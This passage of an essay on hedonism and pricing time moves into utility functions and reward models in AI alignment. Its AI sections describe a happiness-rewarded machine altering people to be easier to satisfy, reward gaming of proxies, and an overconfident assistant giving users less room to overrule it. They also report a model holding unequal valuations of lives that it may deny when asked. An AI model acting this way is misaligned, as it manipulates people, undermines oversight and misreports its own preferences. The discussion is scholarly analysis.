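The third step relies on the widow's view that grief fits her loss, whereas calm would treat the death as if it hardly mattered. Loewenstein finds a similar thought in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where society has engineered away painful emotions. A couple are flying over a crematorium when hot air from its chimney jolts their aircraft upwards. The man realises that the jolt came from someone's cremation and is almost melancholy for a moment, then cheers himself up by thinking that whoever it was had been happy while alive. Huxley intended this society as a dystopia, even though its U-index would be nearly perfect.

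An emotion can fit its object without being worth having. Envy may fit a rival's success, but most people would be glad to be rid of it. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that grief is a good way to respond to a loss, perhaps because it is part of loving someone.

A hedonist can reply that love is one of the main sources of pleasure in most lives, and that someone who could switch off her grief would probably love less. Her family might also find her calm chilling. If so, refusing the pill is a good policy even if only pleasure matters. The usual response is to imagine a pill that works once, in secret, and has no effect on anyone's later feelings. Many people would still refuse it. But the hedonist can say that our intuitions about such a pill are unreliable because they come from ordinary life, where feelings always have consequences. The widow may also refuse it simply because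 of how her mind works, even though taking it would make her life better.

I think a better reply is that the widow owes her husband her grief even though it isn't good for her. A hedonist who says this can still hold that pleasure is all that makes a life go well for the person living it. But saying it means accepting that the right way to spend an hour can be worse for the person spending it, so the meter reading is no longer enough to determine what the hour is worth overall.

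The widow who at first refuses the pill might take it three years later if her grief still kept her from working or sleeping. The pain counts against grief from the beginning, even while she has a good enough reason to bear it.

### Putting a price on an hour

Governments have to compare time with money when they decide, for example, whether a faster road is worth building. They usually rely on what people pay, or say they would pay, to save time. Krekel and MacKerron (2023), in *Back to Edgeworth?*, derived prices from feelings instead, using 2.2 million responses to the Mappiness app from 30,936 people in Britain. They estimated that someone who spent an hour waiting while travelling, as in a traffic jam, would need £17.20 to be as happy as if she had spent the hour doing something else.

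The calculation has three steps:

1. Waiting while travelling lowered happiness by 5.71 points on the 100-point slider, and the average mix of other activities raised it by 2.89. The difference is 8.6 points.
2. A 1% higher income went with 0.009 points more happiness, so 8.6 points correspond to about 956 such increases.
3. One per cent of the median income of £18,200 is £182 a year, which the paper rounds to £0.0003 a minute, or £0.018 an hour. Multiplying by 956 gives £17.20.

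The rounding in the last step matters. Without it, the same figures give almost £20.

The price also depends on the assumption that happiness can be added up over time, as Edgeworth thought. A slightly higher income makes each hour of the year slightly happier, and the method compares the sum of those gains with one bad hour. The sum includes all 24 hours of each day. If extra income doesn't make people happier during eight hours of sleep, the price rises by half, to about £26.

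The effect of income is uncertain too. The app asked about income only once, so Krekel and MacKerron had to compare richer people with poorer ones, who may differ in other ways. Their estimates of the effect ranged from 0.9 to 1.4 depending on the method, and they used 0.9. Using 1.4 would cut the price to about £11. They don't claim that their estimates show cause and effect.

The method also assumes that a driver who avoided the jam would spend the hour on the average mix of other activities. If she was driving to work, she would more likely start work earlier, and working lowered happiness by 1.6 points. The gap would then be about 4.1 points and the price about £8. The method also treats the last ten minutes in a jam as no worse than the first ten, although they are worse for someone who is late for a meeting.

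Krekel and MacKerron are encouraged by an experiment with users of the ride-hailing app Lyft, whose choices implied a value of $19 for an hour of waiting, close to the $21.50 that Krekel and MacKerron estimated. The British government's value for an hour of commuting was lower, at £12.90. But their method can give answers between £8 and £26, so it could match many results. Their first draft of *Back to Edgeworth?* (2022) used the same responses and valued time at £8.30 an hour. Benjamin and colleagues also give a reason to expect prices based on happiness to be higher than prices based on choices. In all seven of their scenarios that involved money, people gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their happiness. If money adds less to happiness than its weight in choices implies, it takes more money to make up for the happiness lost in a bad hour.

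The price put on well-being depends heavily on which kind one measures. In *Using people's feelings to value time*, Krekel and MacKerron propose a unit equal to one point of momentary happiness, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one hour, and value it at about £20. Over a year of 16-hour days, that comes to nearly £117,000. The British Treasury values one point of life satisfaction for a year, also on a scale from 0 to 10, at £13,000. One likely reason is that income is much more weakly related to how people feel from moment to moment than to how satisfied they are with their lives, as Krueger and colleagues point out.

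The same method puts an hour of exercise at £11.70, an hour of work at −£8.40 and an hour of caring for an adult at −£12.60. Such a price may be a reasonable guide to what an hour in a traffic jam is worth, since hardly anyone sits in traffic for its own sake. For the daughter at her parent's bedside, £12.60 is an estimate of the money that would make up for her lower happiness, but she wouldn't necessarily be £12.60 better off without the visit.

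## What a single utility function assumes about human feelings

Krekel and MacKerron's prices put a traffic jam, a workout and a visit to a sick parent on one scale of pounds. AI researchers often make a similar assumption when they specify an AI system's goals using a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome one number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on making AI systems act according to human values. They found that 87% used some form of utility maximisation, 82% let people's preferences stand in for their values, and 79% never defined or described values. The first two figures are probably higher than for the whole field, because Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, mostly about training AI on human preferences, and collected papers that cited them.

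A utility function can represent anything a person cares about, including loyalty and grief, not just pleasantness. But a system that plans someone's week has to give one number to an afternoon of work and another to an evening with friends, and these numbers can reflect the person's preferences accurately only if those preferences have a certain structure.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions

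In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what that structure is. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain their four conditions, which apply to gambles as well as to certain outcomes:

1. Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
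3. Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, even if the coin is biased.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

When someone's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The utilities form an interval scale, like Celsius temperatures.

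Completeness requires a person who prefers neither of two options to be indifferent between them. The woman who couldn't rank her afternoon of work against her evening with friends violates this requirement, because she still couldn't rank them when the evening came with a better dessert. If she had been indifferent, the better dessert would have made her prefer the evening. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference, as between an apple and a banana, from having no preference at all. Completeness rules out having no preference at all, and it also rules out options that are on a par.

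Continuity requires an exact exchange rate. Suppose the woman could try for a promotion that might cost her a close friendship. She would most like to get the promotion and keep the friend, next to keep her present job and the friend, and least to get the promotion and lose the friend. There must then be some chance of losing the friend at which she is indifferent between trying and staying where she is. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the worst outcome is 999 times as far below her present situation as the best outcome is above it. If she would happily take the promotion at no risk but would refuse to try at any risk, however small, then no such chance exists and no utility function describes her preferences.

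Few people are that strict. Anyone who drives to a better-paid job accepts a tiny risk of dying and losing all their friends. But the woman may not know whether the highest risk she would accept is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000, and the rate would be 999 in the first case and 4,999 in the second. Continuity is believable as a rough description of what people will risk, but much less believable if it requires each person to have an exact limit.

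Von Neumann and Morgenstern's unit comes from the risks a person will take, so the rate also measures something different from the one Kahneman and colleagues derived from trade-offs between pleasure and time. Someone could feel that a dinner was worth two hours of running and still gamble as if it were worth three.

AI researchers usually encounter these conditions in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such a reward can represent only goals that exclude both incomparability and incommensurability.

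### Hibbard's proposal to maximise happiness

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed using human happiness as the reward for intelligent machines, and developed the idea in a book the following year. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into far more intelligent machines as their innate emotions, so that people's happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard preferred this to programming machines with laws because, he argued, laws contain conflicts and ambiguities that only an intelligent judge can resolve.

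Hibbard warned against using average happiness as the reward, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. If four people have a happiness of 8 and a fifth has a happiness of 3, the average is 7, and the fifth person's death raises it to 8. He wanted the machines to be like a mother who values each of her children and concentrates on whoever needs her. But a mother with one free evening may have to choose between two children. Hibbard expected machines to learn from well-meaning human teachers how to balance such conflicts.

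Yudkowsky objected that examples of happy people can't settle what counts as happiness. In *Magical Categories*, he imagines a machine trained on pictures of smiles, labeled positive, and pictures of frowns, cats and boats, labeled negative. One rule that fits all these pictures would count a molecule-sized model of a smiling face as a smile, while another that fits them equally well would not. A powerful machine that had learned the wrong rule might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

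Hibbard replied in a 2006 email that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell a model from a person, but that this ability doesn't determine which of them belongs in the category the designers had in mind. Hibbard also pointed to his 2004 revision, in which machines would keep relearning what happiness is from people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought such a machine might mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

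Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, accepted a different objection, that a machine rewarded when people are satisfied can increase its reward by changing people so that they are easier to satisfy. Hibbard said this admission made the argument about smiling faces moot. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks the general problem behind that argument is still real, because people and machines that pursue a measure tend to raise the measure instead of the thing it is meant to represent. For example, teachers whose schools judge them by exam results may teach to the test.

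The objection that Hibbard accepted is more serious, because it would apply even if the machine had a perfect meter of happiness. If the machine altered people to be blissful in an empty room, the meter would accurately give them high readings. A second meter for meaning wouldn't prevent this, since the machine could also alter people to find the empty room meaningful. The objection is therefore to treating people's satisfaction as the goal, whether it is measured on one scale or several.

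### Learning scores from choices

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually rely on people's choices instead of their faces. They show someone two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, note that most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

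P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them.

| Share of choices that favour A | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

The difference in utility between options A and B depends on how consistently people choose A over B, which may have little to do with how much better A is. Suppose that 99% of people choose a fresh dessert over a slightly stale one, and 75% choose keeping a close friend over getting a promotion. The gap in utility between the desserts is then about four times the gap between the friend and the promotion, even though the choice of dessert matters far less. Edgeworth's assumption that all barely noticeable steps in pleasure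 are equal had a similar weakness.

### What an even split can hide

Suppose 100 people choose between an afternoon of work and an evening with friends, and 50 choose each. The formula gives both options the same score, but the split could have at least three different reasons. Further questions could help tell these reasons apart.

| Reason for the even split | If researchers ask the same people again | If the evening includes a slightly better dessert |
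|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | Many switch | Nearly everyone chooses the evening |
| Everyone finds the options incomparable | Many switch | Choices stay close to even |
| Half clearly prefer work and half clearly prefer friends | Nearly everyone repeats their choice | Choices stay close to even |

A reward model's scores can't represent these differences, even if the training data include the better dessert. Suppose that people choose the improved evening over the ordinary one 95% of the time, but split evenly between work and either evening. The even splits require all three options to have the same score, while the 95% preference requires the improved evening to score well above the ordinary one. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for the improved evening, 0 for work and −0.66 for the ordinary evening. The model then predicts that 66%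 of people would choose the improved evening over work, when only half do.

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents designed to find the best option can't identify incommensurable options, which are options that are not equal although neither is better. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, she may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking the choice over. A system that learns only from her choice can't tell which. Looking at the system's confidence doesn't help either, because when it gives two options a 50% chance each, the options may be equal or incommensurable, or the system may be uncertain.

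Wang goes further and says that behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This claim seems too strong for equality, since we can test for that by offering the better dessert. It is more plausible for uncertainty, since someone who doesn't know which activity she would enjoy more may also waver despite the better dessert.

The mistake can affect how much a system defers to people. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a mathematical game in which an AI assistant learns a person's preferences and then decides whether to act or let her decide. They prove that a person who must choose between options she finds incomparable will seem irrational to the assistant, because she may choose differently each time. An assistant that is too sure of what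 she wants and takes her to be irrational has less reason to let her overrule it. A person who was right not to have a preference could therefore lose some control over the decision.

Wang adds that the problem would remain even if everyone agreed about values. Suppose all experts were certain that fairness and efficiency both matter and that no exact weighting of them is correct. An AI agent that weighted them 50:50 would then disagree with every expert.

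Wang's tentative solution is to give an agent several reward models with slightly different weights, and to let it prefer an option only if all of them score it higher. In the earlier example of work and friends, one model could weight absorption at 40% and another at 60%. They would rank work and friends differently, with or without the better dessert, but both would score the evening higher with the dessert. The agent's preferences would then match the woman's. Wang has not tested the idea, and it would be slower and more expensive than using one reward model. Someone would also have to decide where the acceptable range of weights ends. When the models' rankings differ, their scores don't show whether several weights are acceptable or only one is correct and the designers don't know which.

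### An option that no weights select

Many systems score an option on several values, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. Suppose someone rates three ways to spend an evening.

| | Enjoyment | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A party | 10 | 0 |
| An hour with a sick parent | 0 | 10 |
| Helping a friend move house | 4 | 4 |

Let enjoyment have weight w, between 0 and 1, and meaning have weight 1 − w. The party scores 10w, the visit scores 10(1 − w), and helping the friend scores 4w + 4(1 − w), which is always 4. The party scores at least 5 when w is at least a half, and the visit scores more than 5 when w is smaller. So helping the friend never scores highest, whatever the weights, even though it is more meaningful than the party and more enjoyable than the visit.

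Bao and colleagues explain that if we plot any set of options on a graph of enjoyment against meaning, a weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge of the shape that encloses them all. Helping the friend lies inside the straight line between the party and the visit, so a weighted sum never selects it.

Whether it is a mistake to rule out helping friends move, as the weighted sum does, depends on how the values add up over time. Someone who alternates between parties and visits averages 5 for enjoyment and 5 for meaning, and both averages are higher than if she helped friends move every evening. If only her averages matter, ruling it out is correct. But if she wants each evening to have some enjoyment and some meaning, the averages don't capture what she cares about, since none of her evenings has both.

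She can say this and still use a single number for each evening. If we multiply the two scores instead of adding them, helping the friend gets 16 and the other evenings get 0. The example therefore counts against weighted sums but not against utility functions in general, which can combine values in any way that gives each outcome one number.

It also assumes that the steps on each scale are equal. If her ratings are only ordinal, we can replace both 4s with 6s, because the order stays the same. Helping the friend then scores 6 with any weights, and scores highest whenever w is between 0.4 and 0.6. So we need to know how far apart the ratings are before we can conclude that no weights would select an activity.

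### Alternatives and what they cost

One alternative is to give the system a separate reward for each value, known as a vector reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) defends this approach against David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, who had argued that a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. The four had dismissed methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. With separate rewards for enjoyment and meaning, a system can discard any activity that scores lower than another on both. Researchers call the remaining activities the Pareto frontier, and it includes all three evenings in the table.

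Wang describes how researchers used this approach for liver transplants. A donated liver sent farther away may reach a sicker patient, but it deteriorates more on the way. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded deaths, travel distances and regional differences in access under each. They could then rule out any policy that was worse than another in some respect and better in none, and they left the choice among the rest to transplant policymakers.

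Choosing from the frontier is still difficult. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that a system that has to act must use implicit weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, so vector rewards only postpone the comparison. Postponing it can be useful, because people may see consequences they hadn't thought of when they chose the weights. But the frontier also keeps options that everyone would find easy to rank. Wang points out that preventing an atrocity and having a piece of cake can both be on it, because the cake is better on taste.

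Priority rules avoid that problem by putting some values ahead of others. Benavoli and colleagues propose that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over an AI system's current task, so that no amount of success at the task could justify ignoring it. This is the same lexical ordering that ranked any amount of ballet above any number of hot dogs, and it violates continuity. It makes sense for a shutdown button, which someone either presses or doesn't, but it handles work and friendship badly. A system that always put friendship first would sacrifice a whole career for one more minute with a friend.

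A softer rule sets a minimum for one value and maximises another. Bowling and colleagues show that such rules can violate independence. In the example of the three evenings, suppose the rule is to choose the most enjoyable option with an average meaning of at least 4. Helping the friend meets the minimum and the party doesn't, so the rule selects helping. Now suppose a coin toss decides the evening, and tails always leads to the visit to the parent. If heads leads to helping the friend, the gamble averages 2 for enjoyment and 7 for meaning. If heads leads to the party, it averages 5 for both. Both gambles meet the minimum, so the rule selects the one with the party, even though heads would then send the person to the meaningless party that the rule was supposed to exclude.

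A system could also allow for incomplete preferences, as Wang's group of reward models would. Developers could collect suitable data by letting people answer "cannot compare" as well as "equally good". Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty without training in the concepts. In the apartment experiments that Walasek and Brown cite, people did use a "cannot compare" answer when they had one, but they may not all have meant the same thing by it.

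The system then needs a way to choose when it has no preference. It can ask a person, but Wang notes that a self-driving car that asked at every hard choice would be useless and dangerous. It can choose at random, which may be fine for a holiday but seems wrong for a choice like the one Jean-Paul Sartre's student faced, between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. People sometimes resolve such choices by deciding what sort of person to be. An AI agent could do something similar only if it could revise its own goals, and Wang is unsure whether anyone should allow that.

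Developers can also state values in words and let a language model interpret them. They then don't have to choose weights in advance, but Spizzirri objects that "Be helpful and harmless" merely states the conflict between the two values. That is true of a slogan, but a longer text can give reasons, examples and an order of priority. Wang notes that developers who use written principles in training still make the trade-offs with a single reward.

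*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises both preferences and free text as ways to represent values. A preference for career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure, and a ranking can't record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. Free text can include reasons, but nothing in the format separates a real value from a slogan. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about together with their reasons. An assistant with such a model might realise that a user who asks about health cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. The paper acknowledges that this approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

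### The defence of one number

Bowling and colleagues show exactly when a single reward is enough. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions already guarantee one if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A fifth condition is necessary if the reward may depend only on the latest experience, which is called a Markov reward. In that case, the value of an experience t followed by a future h is

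u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for t, and γ(t), between 0 and 1, says how much the future counts after t. When γ is 1, a morning run adds the same amount to the day's value whatever comes after it. Kahneman and colleagues needed a similar kind of independence to add up moments of pleasure, and exercise seems to violate it.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. A weekend gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose a woman wants to work on one day and see friends on the other, in either order, and doesn't want to spend both days the same way. If each day earns a separate reward, then:

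- Friends on Saturday and work on Sunday must beat friends on both days, so work must earn more than friends on Sunday.
- Work on Saturday and friends on Sunday must beat work on both days, so friends must earn more than work on Sunday.

A person who wants variety can still have a single utility function if Sunday's reward can depend on what she did on Saturday. Wanting variety is an argument only against a function that ignores the past. Bowling and colleagues also separate a person's goals from her behaviour, so mistakes such as forecasting errors don't show that her goals lack a utility function. Their theorem doesn't establish whether her goals meet the conditions for having one.

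Another defence is that an agent has to act whichever theory of value is correct. In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, Allan McCay suggests that incommensurability may slow the automation of legal work, where lawyers weigh considerations as different as justice and efficiency. A reader replied that if such values were incommensurable, people would be paralysed, since almost any action might trade one against another. The reader added that someone unsure whether values are commensurable should act as if they are, because she has a reason to choose one option over another only if they are.

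Neither argument is convincing. Someone can avoid paralysis by choosing an option as long as no other is better, as Sen allowed, and on Raz's view she has reasons for both options even if they are incomparable. She also wouldn't learn the exchange rate between the values by acting as if they were commensurable.

The way engineers build self-driving cars offers a stronger argument. Wang explains that a car's software typically picks a path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and that engineers adjust the weights in driving tests. The car will trade some safety for speed whether or not anyone writes down a rate. If the engineers do write it down, other people can examine and object to it. This is a good reason to use explicit numbers for decisions a machine has to make quickly and often. But the weights reflect the engineers' decisions, and a planner with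 weights for work and friendship would likewise reflect a decision about someone's week without measuring how she feels.

### Language models' own preferences

Language models also choose consistently when asked for their own preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Their formula resembles Bradley–Terry, but it gives each outcome a spread as well as an average, to allow for choices that vary.

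Larger models had firmer preferences, and utility functions predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from random answers. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

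Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. They assumed that the utility of saving N lives grows with the logarithm of N. Under this assumption, a modest gap in utility becomes a large ratio of lives, so the ratio is less certain than the finding that the model treated the two countries differently.

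The method leaves little room for options that can't be compared. A model couldn't answer that it had no preference, and Mazeika and colleagues counted firmer choices as a sign of completeness. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would seem evenly split between the options. Smart and colleagues ask whether it is surprising that models behave as utility theory predicts, given that developers train them with methods based on it. The preferences are no less consistent, though, even if they come from training.

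More recently, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal patterns in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent concepts such as joy and hostility. According to a summary by Noqta, the researchers tested how these patterns affected the model's preferences among 64 activities. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern raised the desirability of activities by 212 points on Elo, the chess rating scale, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it. Elo uses the same formula as Bradley–Terry with different units. If two activities were level and only one gained 212 points, the model would choose it about 77% of the time.

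The researchers changed the pattern themselves, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a brain scan that only records activity during choices. It suggests that one emotional representation can influence choices among many unlike activities, as a common currency would. But bliss and hostility differ in more than pleasantness, so the experiment doesn't isolate a scale of valence. It also doesn't show that the model feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that training pushes models to act like characters with human traits, and that they may develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. The model may prefer blissful activities because people write about wanting them.
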